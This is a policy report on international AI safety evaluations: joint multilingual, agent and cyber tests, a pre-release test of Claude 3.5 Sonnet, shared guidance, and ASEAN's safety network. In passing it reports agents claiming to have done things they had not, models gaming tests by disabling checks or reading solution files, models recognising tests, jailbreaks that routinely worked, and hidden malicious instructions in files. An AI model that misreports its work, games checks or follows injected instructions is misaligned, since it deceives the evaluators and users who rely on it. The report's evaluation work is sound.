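The Japanese team saw promise in the judge as a screening tool because it never rejected an answer that the human accepted. That is a reason to trust its rejections, but not the answers it accepts. For Model 1, a human would still have had to read the 359 of 400 answers that the judge accepted to find the 40 it should have rejected.

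Of the several other things that affected the Japanese results, language had the largest measured effect. Attempts to make Model 1 drop its instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For Model 2, the rates were 33% and 23%. But on about 48 privacy prompts, Model 1 gave acceptable answers 91.7% of the time in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer.

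The setup had less effect, at least where the members checked it. They ran the Japanese prompts twice and found the results consistent enough to grade only one run. The language of the replies is a bigger worry, because 62% of those on the 400-prompt set were in English. The test therefore measured how the models reacted to Japanese questions more than how safely they write Japanese.

The graders could also see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided. Someone who knows the judge's verdict may be more likely to agree with it, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher than the published one. The Japanese team recommended hiding this information in future.

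### Agents

In the July 2025 exercise, the members tested agents instead of chatbots. The nine participants from the multilingual report took part again, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes it as the Network's largest test so far.

Singapore's strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages now included Hindi, but no longer Cantonese or Malay. The agents could use 132 simulated tools, such as an email program that didn't send real messages. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the exercise, and the rest came from seven public benchmarks.

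In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) defined a pass differently for three kinds of task. If the user asked for something harmful, the agent had to refuse. If the task was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agent had to do the task and ignore the instruction. If the task was innocent but carried a risk the user had not noticed, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password, the agent had to finish it safely or ask a question.

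The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one passed 23%. The best result in any language was about 57%. In the multilingual exercise, the averages had been 85.1% and 73.7%. Seah and colleagues cautiously concluded that agents may be harder to keep safe than chatbots.

The comparison between the chatbot and agent tests is weaker than it looks. The testers gave several reasons, including different models and topics, but the standard for passing also changed. A chatbot could refuse a harmless question and still get an acceptable grade, whereas an agent failed if it refused a harmless task or tried to do it but could not use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not use the tools, so some of their low pass rate reflects poor tool use rather than unsafe behavior.

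The formula lowers the pass rate a little more because it divides by all tasks, including any that graders marked "NA" because a technical fault made them impossible to judge. If graders passed 70 of the 156 tasks and marked 16 as NA, the pass rate would be 45%, but it would be 50% without the 16. The discrepancy rate excludes NA cases, so the two figures describe slightly different sets of tasks.

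Two LLM judges graded the agents this time. On average, one disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of cases and the other on about 28%. Both were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans. One judge wrote that an agent had started a harmful task but still classed the result as an outright refusal. The organisers had followed Japan's advice in part and kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet.

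An agent's tools also made translation harder. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looks the person up, the search fails, and the agent appears incompetent. Some agents noticed that the tools were fake. In English, Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases for the larger model and five for the smaller one. Those results are weaker evidence of how the agents would behave in real use.

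### Settings in the hacking tests

The British, Australian and EU institutes tested two open-weight models, Model E and Model F, in the cybersecurity strand. They used Cybench and InterCode, a set of 79 easier challenges. They started from the same basic setup, with ten attempts at each task, and changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the results.

Most changes to the test setup, such as rewording the agent's instructions or taking away one of its tools, made no significant difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most, and the models did far better on InterCode than on Cybench. On about half of the InterCode tasks, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a single attempt would have been a poor measure of its ability. Uncertainty about the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

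The institutes also doubled the amount of text an agent could produce, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This led to almost no extra successes. Model E used up its allowance on 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but it was mostly repeating itself without making progress. Model F tended to give up early. A more capable model might make better use of the extra tokens, so the institutes did not assume that 2.5 million would be enough for every test.

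The published accounts disagree about how two models were affected by *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues found that Model E lost accuracy as the temperature rose and that Model F was barely affected, but the British institute's summary reports the reverse. Seah and colleagues' longer report is probably right, because it explains that Model F had additional settings that limited how random its output could become.

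The agents also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but such faults can make a model look less dangerous than it is. For an institute testing whether a model can hack, underestimating its ability is a more serious error than overestimating it.

### Leaks during ordinary office work

South Korea and Singapore followed up on a finding from the agent exercise that agents mishandled private data even when nobody was attacking them. They first reported the results in January 2026, in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) published the full account in June, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

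The two institutes gave three agents twelve everyday tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's first day or handling a refund. An agent might need to look up a colleague's record and then write an email that leaves out the colleague's health information. Another language model played the user and answered the agent's questions.

The institutes fixed the main weakness of the earlier scoring by grading correctness and safety separately. Each task had between 5 and 15 yes/no criteria, which the institutes worded as factual questions where they could. For example, a judge can more easily decide whether an email contained an access key than whether it contained "sensitive information". If the agent never sent the email, the criterion did not count towards the safety score.

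An agent that breaks down early has few chances to leak anything, so it can earn a high safety score from a handful of criteria. Baek and colleagues therefore also tracked how often a criterion did not apply.

No agent completed all the tasks both correctly and safely. Agents often completed a task but mishandled data while doing it, for example by opening records they did not need or writing to the wrong people. Some claimed to have done things they had not.

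The Korean and Singaporean institutes agreed on the scenarios and criteria, but each built its own version of the test environment. The pilot teams had mostly tried to find and remove differences between their setups. Korea and Singapore kept theirs on purpose, to see whether a problem would show up in both environments. If an agent leaks data in both, a quirk of one environment is unlikely to be the cause.

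### The US-UK test of an unreleased model

All the models that members have named in these exercises were already publicly available. Only the American and British institutes have published a joint test conducted before a model's release. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet during a limited period of access and gave the company their findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. They published the results four weeks later in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

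The two institutes covered the same four areas but ran separate tests in each. They compared the model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

| Area | US result | UK result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | similar to the other models on multiple-choice questions, mostly well below human experts | not published |
| Hacking | solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges; best other model 35% | solved 36% of "apprentice" level challenges; best other model 29% |
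| Software and AI development | 57% average improvement of existing AI models; best other model 48% | 66% success in software engineering; best other model 64% |
| Safeguards | public jailbreaks worked in most cases | public and private jailbreaks routinely worked |

This test dealt with more serious dangers than the Network's three exercises, none of which tested biological or chemical risks. The model sometimes did better than the human experts when the American team gave it specialist biology software. The British team used 32 hacking challenges that it had developed privately, and it did not release its biology findings.

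The joint test was weaker than the pilot as a comparison between institutes. The US found the new model slightly worse at hacking than the best older one, solving 13 of 40 challenges (32.5%) against 14 (35%), while the UK found it somewhat better. Because the teams used different challenges, it is unclear whether the method or the model explains the different results. They could also be due to chance, and the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

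Running separate tests let two teams test more in a short time, which matters when a release date is close. It also reduced the need to share secret material. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a technical report to help others check the work, including the instructions for the LLM judge that graded the American safeguard tests.

The result on safeguards was the most worrying, and it shows how limited the influence of such a test was. Both institutes could get past the protections they tested, and Anthropic knew this before the release and went ahead. The institutes called their findings preliminary and pointed out that other models had the same weakness and that a company may have further protections in place.

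### What the larger exercises could not do

The Network's exercises could not inform a decision to release a model, because the models they named had already been released. Singapore AISI warned readers not to take the multilingual results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release". The members also kept the scores anonymous, which removed most of the pressure that a published result can put on a developer. This may have let them speak more frankly, since nobody had to defend a company's reputation while arguing about methods.

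The members also relied heavily on public benchmarks, which may have been in a model's training data. The American institute has since developed a set of 600 private chemistry questions with the firm Scale AI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October 2026. Scale's Max Fenkell stressed that no model had been exposed to the questions before. That would be harder to guarantee if ten governments shared the questions.

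Testing before release has therefore grown mainly through national arrangements. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Microsoft, Google and xAI have backed government testing, according to UC Today's *The New Standard*, and Microsoft has signalled that it wants to expand its cooperation through the International Network as well. This could give more members access to new models if Microsoft followed through and Washington allowed it. The dispute over British access in September 2026 suggests that Washington's permission may be harder to secure.

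### The American role after the pilot

The US helped lead the pilot but is almost absent from the records of the two later exercises. Singapore's summary of the multilingual exercise credits the US with "input and analysis" on the cybersecurity part. The full report on the language tests lists nine participants, none of them American. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) also names no American body.

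The agent report lists the same nine participants, again without the US. However, Seah and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the hacking tests used a version of Cybench, and accompanying agents, that the US's CAISI had created and published. Japan AISI's notice *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* puts the number of participating countries at ten, but it may have counted the Network's whole membership.

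A US body made a small contribution to the multilingual exercise, and its software was part of the agent exercise. Nothing published shows its staff taking part in the agent tests. Their apparent absence fits the timing of the change of government in Washington in January 2025, but American officials have not explained it, and they did attend the Vancouver meeting where the members presented the agent results. The institute has kept working with the Network on methods. CAISI (2026) promised to keep promoting US interests and "gold-standard measurement science" in the Network. The institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

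### Who runs the tests

Adan and colleagues raised a different objection to the exercises. They distinguish between setting the rules of a test, such as what counts as harm and which model acts as judge, and supplying material under others' rules. They found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from grading answers in Kiswahili to writing new fraud tasks, and its staff co-authored the agent report, but there is no record of Kenya running a model.

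The pattern extends beyond poorer countries. Adan and colleagues put the EU's AI Office alone in a category for bodies that ran tests others had designed. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) described the same work as a contribution of "deep technical expertise", and the two descriptions are compatible.

The organisers had a good reason to let Singapore run all the language tests itself. The pilot had shown that small differences in setup could shift a score by several points, and centralising the tests largely removed that problem. But it also removed most of the protection against Singapore's own mistakes. In the pilot, the faulty 89.9% figure was discovered only because two other institutes had run the same questions.

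Japan and Australia kept some of that protection in the multilingual exercise by running the Japanese and Mandarin prompts independently. Kenya could do the same for Kiswahili. Both models tested are open-weight, and the members put the prompts and scoring methods on Moonshot, the free testing toolkit that Singapore used. Kenya would mainly need computing power, which is scarce. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough of it. But running a few hundred prompts takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a model, so the Network's richer members could pay for it without much trouble.

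## The shared guidance on how to evaluate AI

In the International Network's first joint test, one institute's score for a model was more than six points lower than another's on the same maths questions. Such gaps are easier to avoid if institutes agree on methods beforehand, so the members began writing shared guidance. They published a short list of agreed points in February 2026 and a 20-page guide in July.

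### The workshops and the eight agreed points

In December 2025 the members held technical workshops in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and met researchers and companies. On 30 January 2026 NIST published a draft of its own guide to automated testing, NIST AI 800-2, and gave the public until the end of March to comment. Two weeks later the Network published eight points of consensus and five open questions from the workshops. NIST described the consensus as "preliminary", and the AI Security Institute, as coordinator, promised more detailed guidance later in the year.

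The table below restates the eight points as instructions. The examples are invented and describe what testers might write about a model's hacking skill.

| What the evaluator should do | A report that meets the point | A report that does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set a clear objective before building or running the test | Aim: to learn whether the model can break into a poorly protected office network without human help | Aim: to test the model's cyber skills |
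| Explain methods and choices so that others can repeat the test | Model version, prompts, settings and scoring code | The name of a benchmark and a score |
| Fit the model's setup to the purpose of the test | Tuned prompts and hacking tools, because the aim is to find the model's best performance | One bare prompt, then the conclusion that the model cannot hack |
| Check quality, even on a small budget | A note that testers read 30 transcripts and reran four tasks in which a file was missing | A score from transcripts that nobody opened |
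| Report each evaluation separately | One result for finding security holes and one for exploiting them, with the elicitation used for each | A single "cyber score" that averages the two |
| Make the main findings readable for non-specialists | A summary that starts with "the model broke into 12 of 40 practice systems" | A summary that starts with "pass@10 = 0.30" |
| Strengthen validity | A margin of error, and a list of ways in which the practice systems differ from real ones | A claim that a model with 32% is a better hacker than one with 30% |
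| Consider languages and cultures | Refusal rates for malware requests in English, Korean and Kiswahili | A claim that the safeguards work everywhere, based on English requests |

The British and American institutes met several of these points in July 2026, when they tested a Chinese model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They explained in one sentence that their benchmark measured the ability to turn a given security hole into a complete working attack, and they gave a 95% confidence interval for each model's score.

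Most of the points are ordinary good scientific practice, and governments give up nothing by accepting them. But the point about setup leaves testers a choice. An institute worried about misuse wants to see a model's best performance, because a determined attacker will also try many prompts. A hospital buying a chatbot needs to know how it performs when busy staff type one quick question. The members accept both aims, as long as testers choose one and set up the model accordingly.

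### The July guide and its American model

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote the July guide for third-party evaluators, who assess models for governments and businesses. It covers automated tests that others have already built. NIST's draft has a wider audience, including developers and companies that use AI.

The American draft, NIST AI 800-2, has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guide follows the first two and leaves out the interpretation of results. It also borrows three principles for designing a test: testers should be able to compare models, imitate real use and control costs. On most subjects it refers readers to the American document for more detail. The guide cites the January draft, so the Network was building on an unfinished text.

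The guide also uses other members' work. The advice on elicitation draws on a protocol by the British institute, and several passages refer to a testing kit from a Singaporean government agency. A footnote mentions the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which already requires that evaluations be valid and reproducible. But the 27-item bibliography includes none of the Network's own joint tests, even though the members had learned from those tests to check LLM judges against humans and to record every setting.

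The guide covers only part of what the institutes themselves test. It excludes tests of safeguards and of AI agents, which were the subjects of the second and third joint tests. It also excludes *uplift studies*, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than with, say, an internet search. The members said they kept the scope narrow because new testers will probably run automated tests first. ExecutiveGov reports that, according to NIST's draft, such tests work best when the tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well when a human takes part.

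The US has begun to fill one of the gaps alone. In November 2026 it asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.

The July guide also leaves out three of the eight points agreed by February: testing in several languages, reporting each evaluation separately and writing for non-specialists. Its narrow scope explains the last two omissions, which concern reporting. The missing advice on languages is harder to explain, because language was the main subject of the Network's second joint test.

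### How the guide changes a score

Testers who tune their prompts can fool themselves. If they try fifty prompts on the same 200 questions and report the best score, part of that score is luck, because the winning prompt happened to suit those questions. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets:

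- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 questions, to see how the model behaves
- a tuning set of 70 to 80%, to improve the prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of 20 to 30%, which testers do not look at until they have finished tuning

With 200 questions, a tester might put 4 in the first set, 146 in the second and 50 in the third. Basing the final score on only the third set removes the luck but makes the score less precise. If the model answers 60% of those 50 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 14 percentage points. With all 200 questions, it would be about 7 points. The members call their percentages a rule of thumb and say a tester with a very large set of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

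Testers must also decide how to combine several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and testers give it five attempts. If they average the results, the expected score is 20%. If they count a task as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they require at least three successes, it is about 6%. The 67% figure is more relevant to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, and the 6% figure to a business that needs reliable work. The guide lets testers choose the method that fits their purpose but tells them to document it.

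Much of the advice on quality checks is to read through what the model did. A model can score well without solving a task, for example by finding the answers online, disabling a check it fails or opening a solution file left in the test environment. It can also score badly because the company that hosts it runs a degraded version. The members suggest a small trial run first, so that testers can compare the results with the developer's published scores before they spend much money.

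They have no comparable remedy for models that behave differently because they recognise a test. Testers should report when a model writes that it may be in a test, but a model can notice this without writing it down, and nobody yet has a settled way to measure that.

### Risk models, priorities, templates and systems

The July guide partly answers the open question of whether testers should use risk models. When a benchmark measures something only loosely related to the tester's question, the tester can use a threat model to show why the benchmark is relevant. For example, puzzles about web servers matter more if criminals often reach hospital records through such servers. A tester who only wants to compare two AI models does not need a threat model. The EU AI Office's Safety Unit has also written about the opportunities and risks that a test can address. *What information should AI evaluators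 share?*, a paper from Canada's innovation department (ISED), refers readers to that work.

When money and time are short, France's institute, INESIA, recommends that testers start from the decision they want to inform. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, testers should find out who will use the results and which results would change what those people do next, run light tests, and go deeper only if those tests show a signal. For example, if a tax office would reject any chatbot that invents tax rules, the tester should check for invented rules before measuring anything else.

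This saves money when a problem is common, but a light test often misses rare ones. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred times, a test with 30 questions will miss it about three times out of four (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). A light test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no rare but serious problems.

Under the French advice, the tester's client decides what matters, whereas the EU has set a priority by law. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, but it is not obvious how much testing is enough. A paper presented by the Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's science service, applies the EU's legal principle of proportionality to this problem. Under its first step, a test has to provide enough information about a specific risk. In EU law, the next steps are generally to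 check whether a lighter burden would work as well and whether the burden is reasonable given the aim.

The members have not agreed on how flexible report templates should be. ISED expects testers to use templates more often but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation. NIST has set up a group in its AI Consortium to write standard templates for documenting data sets, models, systems and tests. Wide adoption of NIST's templates may settle the question before the Network's members reach an agreement.

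The remaining question was how to test AI systems as well as models. A system is a product built around a model, with filters, databases and tools. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains that a model that invents historical facts might also invent a refund policy when used in a customer-service chatbot, or pay out the wrong refund when used as an agent. A model's high rank on a public leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that a product built on it is fit for use.

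Singapore's institute recommends that testers access the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, but isolated from live services. It also recommends test tasks that resemble the real work. For software that writes medical notes, this means summarising conversations between doctors and patients rather than answering multiple-choice questions. Singapore had some practical experience to draw on. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

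Testing whole systems makes results harder to compare, and comparing results was a main reason for the institutes to cooperate. Two hospitals can build chatbots on the same model and get different error rates because their filters and records differ. Singapore AISI lists this as an unsolved problem and calls for shared reporting standards that would allow comparison without ignoring context.

### How much evaluators should publish

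The members agreed that testers should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They did not settle how much testers should explain when the test itself contains dangerous information.

Publishing as much as possible helps outsiders find mistakes and judge how independent a tester was. Singapore's scoring error in the pilot test came to light because the institutes shared their code with each other. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter asking AI companies to let independent testers work inside them. They wanted these testers to disclose their methods and findings, as well as the access they had and the terms they worked under. For example, if a developer gave the testers only two days with a model, readers need to know that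 before they are reassured by a test that found no problems.

In its paper, Canada's ISED also wants testers to publish as much as they safely can, including at least the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. It proposes confidence intervals for nearly all evaluations. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may not be better.

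The Network's multilingual test, in which Canada took part, did not meet this minimum because the members did not say which model received which score.

The case for withholding details is strongest for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent needs an answer key, and a complete key is close to a set of instructions. Publishing jailbreak prompts that worked on a model gives everyone a way to misuse it, at least until the developer fixes the problem. Testers also have a reason to withhold questions on any subject, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models.

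Canada's answer is *selective disclosure*, in which the amount of detail depends on who receives it:

- The public gets the purpose, a general description of the test and the results, without anything that would help an attacker.
- Trusted bodies, such as governments and the Network's members, can receive sensitive material under controls.
- The developer gets the details of the weaknesses, so that it can fix them.

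When testers keep a data set secret, ISED wants them to publish how they made and checked it, and perhaps some harmless sample questions. For other benchmarks, it recommends holding back part of the data. If a model scores 85% on the published questions and 60% on similar private ones, its training data probably included the published ones. Testers may have to hold back a large part, because a developer can use even a few published questions to generate many similar ones for training.

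The chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the American institute shows how policymakers can use a test's findings without seeing its questions. Scale kept the data private, but told FedScoop which subjects the 600 questions covered, who had written and reviewed them, and how about 30 models had performed. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

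Selective disclosure can leave errors hidden, however, because a description of how experts wrote a data set will not show that some of their answers are wrong. Someone outside the testing team has to see the questions to catch such errors, so the proposal depends heavily on sharing between trusted bodies.

That trust is uncertain even inside the Network, as the dispute over British access in September 2026 showed. ISED names the Network's members as suitable recipients of jailbreak results, but it is unclear how a capable laboratory in a country outside the Network would qualify. ISED's criterion is an established role in improving safety in the public interest, but ISED does not name anyone to decide who meets it.

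Testers could also use secrecy to hide poor work, since they decide what is too dangerous to publish. They could reduce this risk by always stating what they have withheld and why, and by letting a second institute check the withheld material. With those additions, Canada's proposal is better than full publication, which would spread the most dangerous material, or full secrecy, which would leave the public with no reason to believe the results.

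### An agreement on measurement

Two governments could follow the guide exactly, get the same score for a model's hacking skill and make opposite decisions about whether it should be released to the public. Finlay compared the state of AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or even a definition of a car. The Network has started work on shared tests, but it has no agreed limits on what results are acceptable.

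A few of the guide's methods reflect judgements about risk. For example, it suggests that testers use worst-case figures to assess risk and averages to measure typical performance, which gives rare, serious failures more weight in risk assessments.

Singapore's paper comes closest to discussing acceptable risk. It recommends that testers identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, and require a fix and a new test whenever one occurs. For other failures, testers can compare the system with its earlier version, similar products or human performance. Singapore AISI lets testers decide which failures are unacceptable, because there is no universal standard.

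The agreement is also voluntary. The members wrote the guide for outside testers and did not promise to follow it in their own work.

### Who uses the guide

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarised the guide on a government website in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), and ISED described its own proposals as consistent with it. As of early December 2026, no regulator, standards body or testing company outside the members' governments appears to have adopted the guide. The EU's code of practice overlaps with the guide but is a year older, so the overlap is not evidence of adoption.

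Five months is a short time for a guide to be adopted, and demand for one is growing. In September, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. Testers who gain access will need methods, and the guide is free and fairly specific.

Formal standards are the more likely route to wide use. In October the British institute offered to help developers establish best practice that could later inform such standards, but it did not seek to make any of it mandatory (UK AISI, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). In the US, a group in the AI Consortium is writing early drafts of testing standards, which NIST will submit to the industry-led bodies that set such standards. Both projects are national, and the American group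 has little reason to start from the Network's guide because NIST has a longer text of its own.

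## The ASEAN AI Safety Network

The International Network wrote its guidance for people who already test AI systems, and many Southeast Asian governments probably employ few such people. Singapore is the only country in the region that belongs to the Network. On 26 October 2025 the leaders of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional group, adopted a declaration on a body of their own, ASEAN AI Safe, to train officials, share knowledge and bring national policies closer together. More than a year later, neither ASEAN nor Malaysia, which will host the secretariat, appears to have announced that the body has started work.

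### How ASEAN makes decisions

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in 1967. Brunei, Vietnam, Laos, Myanmar and Cambodia joined later, and Timor-Leste became the eleventh member in October 2025, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). The members differ greatly in wealth, and their political systems range from electoral democracies to one-party states.

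The ASEAN Charter, the group's governing treaty since 2008, bases decisions on consultation and consensus. A majority cannot outvote a member, so a government can usually keep a sentence it dislikes out of an ASEAN text. The Charter also commits members not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. If one country's police used a face-recognition system that its neighbours considered unsafe, the neighbours could propose a regional principle on human oversight, but by ASEAN custom they would not publicly demand that the police switch the system off.

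ASEAN can make binding agreements when its members want them. On 14 November 2026 its ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which ASEAN expects to take effect in early 2027. Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn described it as legally binding and region-wide. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, Kao (2026) called the agreement's AI content "cooperation", and Malaysia's trade minister named cross-border payments and uniform customs declarations as the agreement's two priorities. The members will therefore accept legal duties on payments and customs, but they have so far chosen voluntary texts on AI safety.

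Three ASEAN bodies deal with AI. The digital ministers meet once a year, a standing meeting of senior officials works under them, and the Working Group on AI Governance supports the senior officials. In the *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025), the ministers widened the working group's job to cover AI policy, safety, laws, regulations and standards. ASEAN therefore had a body responsible for AI safety policy before its leaders created the AI Safety Network.

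### Malaysia's proposal

Malaysia proposed the network and, as ASEAN chair in 2025, made it one of its "Priority Economic Deliverables", the goals it wanted the group to reach that year. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok in January 2025. Malaysia's Ministry of Digital then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) by MyDIGITAL, an agency under the ministry. The ministry worked through a policy centre that MyDIGITAL hosts with the World Economic Forum.

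In August, Kao (2025) said in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* that Malaysia was leading the drafting of a declaration. The leaders were to endorse it in October, and the first rollout was to follow by early 2026, according to The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025).

The leaders kept to the October date. ASEAN's chair changes every year, which favours goals that leaders can complete by signing a document before the year ends. At the summit, ASEAN (2025) counted 12 of Malaysia's 18 deliverables as fully complete. MyDIGITAL called the network a key legacy of Malaysia's year as chair, although the network had no office, staff or money yet.

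### What the leaders agreed

The leaders began by reaffirming their "shared interest in unlocking the significant potential" of AI while mitigating its risks (ASEAN, 2025). The phrase came almost unchanged from a joint statement that ASEAN and the United States had issued in Vientiane a year earlier (ASEAN, 2024). The title of that statement included the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which President Biden's executive order on AI also used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but ASEAN kept the older wording.

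CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* gives a fairly detailed account of the rest. CADE, a project that helps civil-society groups take part in digital policy, mentions four problems that the governments acknowledged: misinformation, fraud, harms that cross borders, and uneven technical capacity among the members. To deal with them, the network would:

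- share knowledge and good practice among the members
- coordinate research and bring different disciplines together
- help governments and regulators build up their skills
- support national and regional safeguards for AI systems
- work with universities, companies, civil society and partners outside the region

Testing models is not on this list, although joint research could come to include it.

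If a gang in one ASEAN country used a chatbot to befriend people in another and talk them into a false investment, the victims' government could learn through the network how others detect such chatbots. Its regulators could also train with colleagues who had already handled a case. The network could not order the gang's host country to act or make the chatbot's developer change the product.

The network's legal basis limits what it can do. CADE and Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* both describe it as voluntary and non-binding, and it respects national sovereignty. It also ranks below the existing bodies, since its task is to support the senior officials and the working group.

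The leaders left it to ministers to define how the network would operate and to find a lasting funding model. Malaysia was to coordinate this work and bring a formal proposal to the digital ministers.

CADE saw a clear role for civil society in the declaration and called it an "integral component" of the network's design. This reading is generous, because the passages CADE quotes list civil society among the groups that should collaborate, alongside industry, universities and foreign partners. A rights group could cite those passages when asking to join a meeting, but they don't give it a seat or a vote.

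### From the declaration to the secretariat

The digital ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026 and endorsed the leaders' declaration. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026) reported that he expected the network to strengthen cooperation on "capacity-building, regulatory preparedness and safeguard measures".

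The ministers also set out their common plans in ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026). In the eighth of its ten clauses, which covers AI, they agreed to harmonise policy and strengthen safety efforts "under the lead of" the working group, and they named ASEAN AI Safe as an example of a supporting mechanism. The activities they listed were sharing good practice on AI infrastructure, exploring real uses, and setting up sandboxes. In regulation, a sandbox is usually a trial in which a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, whereas testers of AI agents use the word for a closed-off computer environment.

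Most of these activities would help countries use AI. The clause does not mention testing the most advanced models. The ministers also did not settle the network's budget or operating rules in the Hanoi text.

Six months later, on 18 July 2026, Kao told a meeting in Shanghai that ASEAN AI Safe "will be formally established within this year". He called it the first AI safety network endorsed by a whole region.

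The table shows what was publicly known in early December 2026.

| Part of the network | Position |
| --- | --- |
| Political basis | Leaders' declaration of October 2025; digital ministers' endorsement of January 2026 |
| Host | Malaysia, with the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur |
| Formal launch | Due in 2026 according to Kao; no known announcement |
| Operating rules and funding | A task for ministers; no known published decision |
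| Director and staff | No known announcement |
| Work plan | No known announcement |
| Tests or guidelines of its own | None known |

ASEAN publishes little about its working-level meetings, so officials may have done more than is public. But the rollout planned for early 2026 did not happen on schedule, and if the ministers have agreed a budget, they have not told the people who might work with the network.

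The leaders met again in Manila from 15 to 17 November 2026. Their new text on AI was a declaration on helping micro, small and medium-sized businesses adopt it. Xinhua's reports on the opening and close of the summit don't mention ASEAN AI Safe, but they are short, so this is only weak evidence that the leaders did not discuss it. The digital ministers have met every January or February since 2024, and their next meeting would be a natural occasion to launch the network if it has not launched by the end of December.

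### Eleven unequal members

ASEAN AI Safe would have a secretariat rather than testers like the British institute's, and some of the governments it would connect have nobody who tests models. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) listed its aims as good practice, training, research and partnerships. Members of the International Network that do little testing, such as Kenya, can still send people to grade a model's answers. Testing capacity varies more within ASEAN, as three of its members show.

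Singapore's testing institute led the language tests in the International Network's joint exercises. In ASEAN AI Safe, it would mostly teach the other members.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems by risk. It took effect in March 2026 and created an immediate need for technical skill. If a hospital buys software that reads X-rays, for example, someone has to decide whether it counts as high-risk and whether the seller's evidence is good enough. Vietnamese officials could benefit a good deal from a regional network that trained them to read evaluation reports, even if they never ran tests themselves.

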